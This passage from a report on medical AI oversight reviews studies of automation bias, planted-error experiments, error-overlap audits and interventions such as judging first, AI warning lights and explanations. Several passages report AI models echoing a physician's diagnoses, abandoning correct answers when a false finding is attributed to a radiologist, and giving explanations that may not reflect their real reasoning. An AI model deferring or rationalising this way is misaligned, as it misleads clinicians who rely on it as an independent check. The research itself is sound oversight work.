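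Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much human and AI errors overlap outside medicine. They gave 3,957 questions, such as whether a statement was true or an AI agent's plan was unsafe, to 416 people recruited online and to two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the two models. Zöller and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2,133 written medical cases, where the AI models' errors were more like one another's than like physicians' errors. These results favour a human reviewer over a second AI, although human and model errors are still far from independent.

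In the same experiment, panels of three people working without AI answered 62.5% of the questions correctly and Sonnet answered 65.3%. The panels were right on 12.7% of all questions where Sonnet was wrong, and wrong on 15.5% where Sonnet was right. Always taking the panel's answer over Sonnet's would therefore lower accuracy by 2.8 points. A rule that picked the right answer whenever either side had it would score 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of question sets, confidence measures and pairings, but even with the best rule for each one, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

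#### How working together increases the overlap

A reviewer's check can also stop being independent once they see the AI's work. In one of the arrangements that Shi and colleagues tested, Gemini split each question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall human accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but the share of Gemini's errors where people gave the right answer fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The comparison was not a controlled test of the assistance, but it shows why a hospital can't judge its reviewers by overall accuracy. Their accuracy may rise because they agree with the AI when it is right, even as they catch fewer of its mistakes.

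A physician's diagnosis can also influence the AI's. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, describes a trial in which 70 American physicians worked through written cases with an AI. In a later analysis of 58 exchanges, the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen the physician's list, and in 3% when it answered first. A doctor who tells a chatbot they suspect migraine may therefore get back a well-argued case for migraine and mistake it for an independent second opinion.

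According to Seugling's (2026) newsletter, *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, a late-2026 paper in JAMA Internal Medicine argues that the reasoning errors of clinicians and chatbots add up instead of cancelling out. In an extreme case, the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and a clinician catches none of its errors and changes 10% of its correct answers to wrong ones. The formula then gives a final error rate of 19%. Real reviewers usually catch some errors, so stacking is more a warning about how badly review can go than a prediction. Bihorac reports that W. Michael Brode, in a review in the same journal, recommends that clinicians form their own assessment before consulting AI and asks developers to build that step into their software.

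### An audit of shared errors

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that hospitals measure error overlap before they adopt an LLM. The paper, which is conceptual and reports no new data, starts from the observation that clinicians and LLMs tend to fail for different reasons. Clinicians get tired and give too much weight to diagnoses they have met recently. LLMs invent facts and can change their answers when the same information is reordered. These different causes make it plausible, but not certain, that the errors fall on different cases.

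A 1986 software engineering experiment supports that caution. Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and in mammography, the lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

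For the audit, clinicians record a diagnosis and plan for each case without seeing the AI's output. The hospital runs the AI on the same information and compares both answers with a reference standard chosen in advance. It sorts each case into one of four groups: both right, only the AI wrong, only the clinician wrong, or both wrong. The hospital then repeats the exercise with clinicians using the AI, because the first round doesn't measure how often they would follow its mistakes.

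Amoei and colleagues illustrate the audit with 1,000 invented cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 8.0% of them, only the AI in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the AI's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.71% of cases, but the 1.5% in the example is 2.1 times as high. They suggest that a hospital might reject a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the level expected by chance, with a stricter limit for cases that could cause serious harm.

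That threshold looks too strict to be useful. In the example, the correlation between the two sets of errors is only about 0.1, and the clinician is right in 80% of the cases that the AI gets wrong. Few hospitals would want to reject such a pair. The test also needs a very large sample. By the paper's calculation, a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. Counting the four groups is still useful because it can show a hospital which kinds of cases both the clinician and the AI get wrong, so that it can avoid using the tool on them.

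The paper is more practical about where to place the reviewer. It proposes that clinicians record their own judgement in every case before seeing the AI's answer, and that a second, independent clinician review the case if the two disagree. Reviewers would also focus on cases with warning signs, such as an unsupported citation, an answer that changes when the AI runs again, or a rare or urgent illness, instead of checking a fixed share of all cases. After launch, the hospital would keep recounting the errors that the AI and clinicians share, since a new version of the AI can be more accurate overall yet fail more often where clinicians also fail. Staffing is again the weak point, because the plan needs a second clinician in the cases where the first is uncertain or mistaken.

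### Why rare errors are hard to watch for

The table above holds *c* constant as the AI improves, which is probably too optimistic. People find it hard to keep looking for something that rarely appears. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers of AI output behave the same way, the catch rate falls as the AI improves. They may also overrule the AI less often, which would offset some of the loss.

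The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial processes. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, and then ask a person to make sure the automation is working. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. The supervisor also gets little practice at the task but must take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the task is hardest. She concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most investment in training that person.

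A doctor who approves AI drafts must act on each one rather than passively monitoring, but has less information than a plant operator with a set of gauges. AHRQ notes that clinicians must stay alert for errors with little insight into how the AI reached its conclusion.

### Measuring the catch rate

Hospitals can easily count how often reviewers accept the AI's output, but they can't tell from that number whether review works. Suppose an AI gets 20 out of 1,000 answers wrong. A perfect reviewer corrects those 20 and accepts the other 980. A useless reviewer misses all 20 and replaces 20 correct answers with wrong ones. Both accept 98% of the AI's answers, but the first leaves no errors and the second leaves 40.

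Planted errors solve this problem, because the hospital knows which outputs are wrong. It might change a dose in some AI drafts or delete a mention of kidney disease, then count how many changes the reviewers correct. The software must remove every planted error after the reviewer has acted and before anything reaches a patient.

The number of planted errors determines how precise the result is. With *n* of them, the 95% margin of error on the catch rate is about

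1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*)

The margin is widest when *c* is 50%, so keeping it within 10 percentage points for any *c* requires an *n* of about 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.10², or 96. If reviewers catch 48 of 96 planted errors, the true catch rate probably lies between 40% and 60%. A margin of 5 points requires about 384 planted errors. A clinic that handles 400 drafts a week and plants errors in 2% of them would need 12 weeks to reach 96.

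Ninety-six planted errors are enough for one overall estimate, but comparing doctors or types of error would take 96 for each doctor or type. Even the overall estimate needs more if a few people do all the clinic's reviewing, because the planted errors are then not independent tests. The errors should also be as subtle as real ones and nearly as rare. If a third of the drafts in a test are wrong, reviewers will soon notice and check more carefully than they usually do.

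The false override rate, *f*, needs a separate measurement, using outputs that experts have confirmed are correct. Because *f* is usually small, this takes a larger sample. Measuring a rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point requires about 1,500 confirmed outputs. Few clinics could obtain that many, but when an AI is rarely wrong, a half-point difference in *f* can determine whether the reviewer reduces or increases errors.

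## Experiments that plant errors in the AI's advice

A clinic that plants errors in its AI's output has to remove each one before it reaches a patient. Researchers avoid this problem by testing clinicians on written cases or old scans. They attach AI advice to each case, make some of it wrong on purpose, and count how often the clinicians follow the wrong advice.

### Choosing the comparison

The measured effect of wrong advice depends on what researchers compare it with. Suppose doctors reading a set of scans are right 70% of the time alone, 90% with correct advice, and 50% with wrong advice. Their accuracy with wrong advice is 40 percentage points lower than with correct advice, but 20 points lower than with no advice. A hospital that wants to know how much worse its doctors do with wrong advice than alone needs the smaller figure, because the larger one also includes the benefit they would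 have gained from correct advice.

A stricter measure counts only the cases in which a clinician was right without the AI but switched to its wrong answer after seeing it. This leaves out errors the clinician would have made anyway. A catch rate includes those errors, so it does not distinguish a doctor who could not have recognised the mistake from one who knew better and gave way. More training might help the first doctor, while the second might only need to answer before seeing the advice.

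### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 40 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with an AI rating, which was deliberately wrong for 12 of the 40. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports that in this experiment, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

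The loss of good advice accounts for part of these drops, but it can't plausibly explain all of them, because inexperienced radiologists working alone would then rate only about one mammogram in five correctly. Experience helped, but even the very experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI was wrong.

Older decision-support software had similar effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera that covered tasks such as reading electrocardiograms and giving drugs. In that analysis, wrong advice from the software raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

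The effect may not be specific to machines either. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers told clinicians that some of it came from an AI. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate under either label. What is called "automation bias" may therefore be partly a general readiness to take advice. If so, a wrong reading from a specialist in the capital could mislead a nurse too.

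A second AI isn't necessarily a tougher reviewer. Roy and colleagues had four AI models answer questions about medical images, then gave them a false finding. The strongest model abandoned a correct answer in 1 of 13 cases when the finding came from a software tool, and in 10 of 13 when the researchers attributed it to a radiologist. The pilot was small, and the two kinds of finding reached the model in different ways, so the radiologist's authority may not explain the whole gap.

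### Doctors trained to question the AI

Teaching clinicians how AI goes wrong is an obvious remedy. For their 2026 NEJM AI trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had already completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically.

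Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as the usual medical references, but they didn't have to. The researchers randomly chose 22 physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The other 22 received the recommendations unaltered. Three physicians who didn't know which version each participant had received then scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

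The physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

The averages understate the effect of the errors because they cover all six cases, and only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the physicians given flawed advice chose the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with a planted error. Some of them may have avoided an error without detecting it. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the others never saw its mistakes.

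The trial shows that physicians were still open to serious mistakes after 20 hours of training. Ashoo writes that the training made no difference to automation bias, but the trial can't show that, because every participant had taken the course and untrained physicians might have done worse. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a further safeguard with 72 AI-trained physicians.

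Qazi and colleagues also had no group working without AI, so their trial cannot show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice. Two other experiments made that comparison. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Those who saw inaccurate AI predictions chose the right treatment significantly less often than clinicians working alone. They gave more unnecessary treatment and left more patients without treatment they needed.

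Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations gave no significant improvement over no explanation.

### Mistakes in drafted text

Doctors have to search a long AI draft for mistakes, whereas with an AI diagnosis they know which claim to examine. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area would catch errors in such drafts. The physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 messages from fictitious patients and could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*,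 the physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average, and only one of the 20 corrected all four.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error.

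Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the flawed drafts unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited each flawed draft without correcting the error. A hospital that treats edits as a sign of careful review would have counted those physicians as careful. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered its drafts safe to use, although all but one had sent at least one reply containing an error.

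The 15.8% catch rate in the previous section comes from a September 2026 experiment with junior clinicians, published in npj Digital Medicine. Ashoo adds that 13% of them didn't find any false statements in the simulated cases they reviewed. Inexperience probably explains some of this, but practising physicians in the message study also missed most errors, catching roughly 33%. The texts and mistakes differed between the two studies, so the gap in catch rates is weak evidence of how much experience helps.

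The junior clinicians did no better when the stakes were higher, and the physicians in the message study also did not reliably stop the most dangerous errors. Fifteen of the 20 physicians missed the child's ketoacidosis, and at least 13 missed the misspelled drug name. The study planted only four errors, which is too few to rank one kind against another.

### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

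Clinicians who miss individual errors might still learn from experience that a tool is unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments in which the AI's labels for patients were worthless and the physicians could see how the patients fared.

The physicians imagined treating an invented disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 patients. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned at once whether the patient had recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it, whatever their label.

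The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled high-sensitivity but only 56% of those labeled low-sensitivity, so nearly half of the second group went without an effective treatment. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, which is the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it. On average, they gave 69.5 for the high-sensitivity group and 51 for the low-sensitivity group.

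In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, exactly 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The physicians still gave the drug to 78% of the high-sensitivity patients and 37% of the others, and they rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second.

Because they followed the labels, physicians also saw less of the evidence that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 high-sensitivity patients untreated, too few to show how those patients do without the drug. But the physicians treated plenty of patients with each label, and most did not use the fact that both groups were equally likely to recover after treatment to reject the labels.

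Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to a classification can be sensible when a doctor knows nothing about the disease. They didn't tell the physicians whether the AI had been validated, and many may have assumed it had. No group received labels from another source, so the experiments can't separate trust in AI from trust in classifications generally. Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable were not detectably more influenced by its labels.

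Even with those limits, the result gives reason to doubt that clinicians will notice a biased tool unaided. These physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately, and the disease had only one treatment. In practice, a doctor may wait months for an outcome or never hear about it, and patients differ in many other ways, so a biased tool would be much harder to spot.

### Errors that nobody planted

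In the experiments on mammograms, diagnoses and patient messages, clinicians who received planted errors were given advice that was wrong between 22% and 50% of the time. Two trials from 2026 planted no errors, so any mistakes in the advice were the AI's own.

#### Discharge summaries

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial with real patients at a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to either conventional discharge documents or documents that an LLM drafted and a doctor reviewed. They could analyse 117 cases, 58 of which had AI drafts.

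The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support in the child's record, but they corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly. A wrong expansion can read naturally. For example, if a doctor wrote "MS" for morphine sulfate and a model expanded it to "magnesium sulfate", the sentence would still name a plausible drug.

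The catch rate was therefore 82% for unsupported additions and 27% for wrong expansions. With 22 errors of each kind, each figure has a margin of error of 15 to 20 points, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Differences in training or workload can't easily explain it either, because both rates come from the same department reviewing the same set of drafts. The combined catch rate of about 55% would describe neither kind of error well.

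The researchers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records. That is encouraging, but with only 58 AI-drafted records, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 5% (roughly 3/*n* when a sample of *n* contains none). Families understood the information roughly equally well with either kind of document.

#### Lung pathology

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, tested an AI model called PulmoFoundation with eight pathologists. Each pathologist diagnosed the same 658 cases twice, once with the model's prediction on screen and once without it, with a four-week break between rounds. The researchers randomised which round came first and collected 5,264 pairs of readings. With the AI, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, and the median time per case fell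 from 95 to 76 seconds.

The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of the assisted readings (2.3%). The pathologists gave the correct diagnosis in 26 of these (21.7%) and the model's wrong diagnosis in 93. In 81 of those 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without the AI but adopted the model's mistake. Guo and colleagues classify those 12 readings, 0.2% of the total, as harm from adopting an AI error. "Harm" here means a worse diagnosis in the experiment, since the readings did not affect any patient's care.

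The 0.2% is low mainly because the model was rarely wrong. In the 120 readings where it was wrong, the pathologists working alone had been wrong in at least 81 and therefore right in at most 39. The model's mistakes thus turned at least 12 of 39 correct judgements into wrong ones, or about three in ten. These figures also rest on only 15 cases that the model got wrong, each read by all eight pathologists.

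The pathologists and the model often made errors on the same cases. Working alone, the pathologists were wrong in about 17% of all readings, but in at least 67.5% of the readings where the model was wrong. The model mostly failed on cases that were hard for people too, where a human check helps least. Researchers who plant errors can attach wrong advice to easy cases, which may make reviewers look better at catching errors than they would be in practice.

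Pathologists made more errors by ignoring the model's correct advice than by following its wrong advice. In roughly 350 readings, they gave a wrong diagnosis when the model had shown them the correct one, nearly four times the 93 readings in which they repeated the model's mistake. The model was right in 97.7% of the readings, but the pathologists who saw its predictions were right in only 91.7%. By the error formula in the previous section, human review in this trial raised the error rate from 2.3% to 8.3%.

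This doesn't mean that the hospital should remove its pathologists. All eight worked at one hospital, which had also supplied slides for developing the model, so the model may be less accurate elsewhere. In practice, pathologists can also order further stains or check the patient's history. But a study that looked only for automation bias would have missed the larger source of error in this trial.

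### What affects whether reviewers catch an error

The table shows how often reviewers reached the right answer, or corrected the text, when the AI was wrong.

| Task | Reviewers | Right or corrected when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rating mammograms | Inexperienced radiologists | 19.8% |
| Rating mammograms | Very experienced radiologists | 45.5% |
| Diagnosing written cases | Physicians with AI training | About 62%, estimated from the averages |
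| Correcting replies to patients | Primary care physicians | About 33% |
| Finding false medical statements | Junior clinicians | 15.8% |
| Removing unsupported additions | Emergency doctors | 82% |
| Correcting wrongly expanded abbreviations | Emergency doctors | 27% |
| Diagnosing lung tissue | Pathologists | 21.7% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the professions, because the cases differed in difficulty and some reviewers would have been wrong without any AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. The experiments suggest some reasons for that variation.

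#### Expertise

Experience usually helps people resist wrong advice. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, inaccurate predictions harmed the decisions of advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, more than those of physicians.

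Less experienced clinicians also gain the most when the AI is right. In the lung trial, junior pathologists improved by 12.5 points with the model and senior pathologists by 4.4. A clinic without a specialist may therefore benefit most from an accurate AI and be least able to protect patients from its mistakes. The tool's accuracy matters more there than in a teaching hospital.

But experts are not always the least affected. Roy and colleagues cite an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers found by the weakest readers by 1.6 percentage points but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six strongest. Strong readers make more correct judgements that the software can change for the worse, so an average across all readers can hide a decline among the best.

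#### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues studied time pressure by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from an AI. In each round, half the images had a time limit. The AI improved performance overall, but the experts abandoned correct judgements for wrong AI estimates at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates of 6% to 11%.

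The time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Researchers often measure how far someone moves towards advice with the weight of advice. If *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate, then

weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, the AI estimates 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%. The pathologist moved 10 points across a 20-point gap, so the weight given to the advice is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment in which family doctors assessing cancer risk gave an AI's advice an average weight of 0.54.

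Moving halfway towards good independent advice is reasonable, and often better than ignoring it, but the same habit can pull a correct estimate towards a bad one. In a separate statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate, and more strongly under time pressure. Experts with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the review is independent.

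Lack of time can't fully explain missed errors. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes for each written case, far longer than a doctor is likely to spend on a drafted reply, and they still lost accuracy.

#### Visibility of the error

An error's visibility seems to matter a great deal. The emergency doctors could recognise an unsupported addition as something they had not recorded, but to catch a wrong expansion they had to stop at a plausible phrase and remember what the original abbreviation meant. Visibility isn't enough by itself, though, since most physicians in the message study missed a misspelled drug name on the page in front of them.

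Ashoo divides checking an AI's medical answer into three steps, each harder than the one before. The doctor confirms that the sources exist and contain the claims, then checks that the AI has interpreted them correctly, and finally decides whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits this patient. Many mistakes show up only at the last step. For example, the AI might cite a real trial accurately but apply its result to a patient whose kidney disease would have excluded them from the trial. Ashoo notes that there is little direct evidence on how well doctors catch errors of this kind.

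### From missed errors to harm

Experiments with planted errors in several medical specialties have shown that reviewers often miss mistakes. These experiments can't measure how many patients are harmed, because that also depends on how often the AI is wrong.

In the message study, 4 of 18 drafts were wrong and the physicians caught about a third of them. The same rates in practice would leave 148 wrong replies in every 1,000. If a real tool were wrong in 2% of drafts and physicians still caught a third of its errors, about 13 in every 1,000 replies would be wrong.

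The catch rate would probably change, however. People find rare targets harder to spot, so doctors might catch fewer errors when only one draft in fifty is wrong. On the other hand, they might take more care with real patients than in an experiment. A doctor who knows the child in the message might call the parents instead of approving a reply about a stomach bug. Nobody can tell from these experiments which effect is stronger.

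An error that gets past the doctor doesn't always hurt the patient. A pharmacist may query a misspelled drug name, and outdated vaccination advice may not affect someone who is already vaccinated. But the missed ketoacidosis could kill a child within days.

Qazi and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is well behind current ones. Their result is still useful evidence about how physicians respond to a wrong recommendation, because the researchers planted the errors themselves, but it doesn't show how often a newer model would give one.

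The low rate of harm in the lung trial depends on the model's accuracy in the same way. Pathologists abandoned a correct diagnosis in 12 of the 120 readings (10%) where the model was wrong. If a hospital's new slide scanner raised the model's error rate from 2.3% to 10%, and pathologists responded to its errors as they did in the trial, they would abandon a correct diagnosis in 1% of all readings, up from 0.2%. They would still correct only about a fifth of the model's mistakes.

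## Experiments on how to make the human check work better

Because reviewers miss so many wrong outputs, researchers have tested changes to when clinicians see the AI's answer, what comes with it, or what the AI does when it is likely to be wrong. Several of these changes improved accuracy, but some of those also caused new errors, and improving accuracy doesn't always help people catch the AI's mistakes.

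### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Brode, in a review, and Amoei and colleagues, in an audit plan, both ask clinicians to record a judgement before they see the AI's answer. This is usually called cognitive forcing. A doctor who first reads the AI's answer of "heart failure" may look mainly for signs that fit it. If the doctor has already written down "pneumonia", they should notice the difference.

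An experiment published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026 tested whether judging a case before seeing the AI's answer helps physicians when the AI becomes unreliable. According to Neely's *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help while the researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Those who judged each sound before seeing the AI's answer did no better than those who saw the answer first. In the last block, when the AI's reliability was 0%, they did worse, with 52% right compared with 65%.

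The AI was wrong on every case in that block, so these two percentages are also the rates at which physicians caught its errors. They don't prove that judging first is harmful, because the groups were small enough for chance to explain much of the 13-point gap, and 38% of the physicians were still in training. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the audio and visual cues, so the physicians' first judgements may have been unreliable too, and committing to a judgement protects a doctor only if it is sound.

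*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders using an AI that was working normally. This is the trial of 70 American physicians in which the AI often repeated the diagnoses they had given it. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases, with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. In one group, the AI offered its diagnoses and next steps before the physicians wrote theirs. In the other, the physicians first answered using ordinary references, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and finally kept or revised those answers. The AI could also set out where it and the physicians disagreed and criticise each diagnosis.

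The physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they judged first, and 85% when the AI went first. The 3-point gap between the two orders was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial could only detect gaps of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians who stuck to their own answers probably lost some of the benefit of its advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites similar findings from earlier research, in which suggestions from diagnostic software improved accuracy if they came before physicians had formed a hypothesis, but did little if they came afterwards.

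Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's advice, so their trial can't show whether judging before or after seeing that advice protects better against wrong advice. The heart-sound experiment did test this, and judging first didn't help. The evidence for cognitive forcing as a safety measure is therefore weaker than its popularity suggests.

Judging first still has the clear advantage of leaving a record of the physicians' initial answers. In the group that judged first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physicians saw the AI's answer and fell in 12. Nobody could have identified those 12 without the first answers on file. A hospital could use the same kind of record to count how often its doctors abandon correct decisions. Judging first added about a minute per case in this trial, or a minute and a half once Everett and colleagues left out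 six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

The AI also needs to answer independently of the doctor. The researchers told the AI to disregard the doctor's earlier answers, but those answers still sometimes influenced it. A safer design would give the AI only the case, store its answer, and reveal that answer after the doctor has committed to one.

### Warning lights from other AI models

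If doctors can't check every recommendation closely, warnings could direct their attention to the ones that need it most. Qazi and colleagues tested this after finding that physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the advice was flawed. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors.

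The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, to set realistic expectations, and an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light for each case. Each rating was the average of ratings from three LLMs from different model families. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group that saw the accuracy information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

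In the earlier trial, flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points, so the gain from the warnings may make up for about half of such a loss. The comparison is rough because the second trial used a newer model and different physicians. The physicians also saw the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

A larger doubt is that an AI checker may miss real errors more often than planted ones. Researchers choose the planted errors, so there is little reason to expect other models to make them too, but when a model makes an error of its own, other models often fail on the same case. Suppose the AI that gives the advice and the AI that checks it are each wrong in 10% of cases. If researchers plant an error in a randomly chosen case, the checker has a 90% chance of getting that case right. But if the two AIs' errors are as strongly correlated as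 those of the two models that Shi and colleagues tested outside medicine, the checker would be wrong in 64% of the cases where the adviser had made a real error, and might show a green light for many of them.

Averaging three models should help somewhat, but this kind of warning light uses more AI to correct AI, and a false green light could make a doctor less careful than no light at all. Too many false red lights would cause alert fatigue, so the threshold for a warning matters, as it does for the alerts in the Nairobi clinics. To find out whether the lights work, a hospital should test them on the model's own past mistakes as well as on planted ones.

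### Explaining the answer

An explanation might let a doctor spot a faulty step in the AI's reasoning. It might also make a wrong answer more persuasive, as the misleading explanations did in Teng and colleagues' trial with medical students. Spitzer and colleagues tested whether the form of the explanation matters. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and asked each radiologist to diagnose the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image.

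The first group worked without AI. The second saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation. The third saw a list of the five most likely diagnoses, with a short justification for each, and the fourth saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place.

The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) than those working without AI. An unexplained diagnosis improved accuracy by 5.0 points and a list by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Step-by-step reasoning was also significantly better than either alternative.

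Spitzer and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the AI's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, the radiologists followed the advice 80.0% of the time if it headed a list, 30.4% if it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 30.6% if it came with little or no explanation. So the reasoning made wrong advice no easier to reject than little or no explanation did. These percentages rest on few mistakes, since GPT-4 got only four of the 20 cases wrong when it reasoned step by step.

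Some of the gain came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% without it. After adjustment for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with an unexplained answer. But the researchers found no significant effect when they compared only cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format. That comparison left out the cases where the format changed the AI's answer, so it had less chance of finding a difference.

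The result for lists is more surprising, because medical schools teach doctors to consider several possible diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a ready-made list of five diagnoses from an AI looks complete, so doctors stop looking for others. Doctors may search more widely when they write the list themselves.

Step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, about three times the 63-word average for bare answers. That length is manageable for one difficult scan but a burden for a doctor with forty drafts to approve. An explanation also may not describe how the model reached its answer, so a doctor who checks every step may only be checking a justification that the model produced to fit its conclusion.

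### Letting the AI abstain

Gitau's proposal that an AI refer uncertain cases to a person assumes that a clinician who gets no answer from the AI will decide as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in their experiment on acute respiratory failure, reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*.

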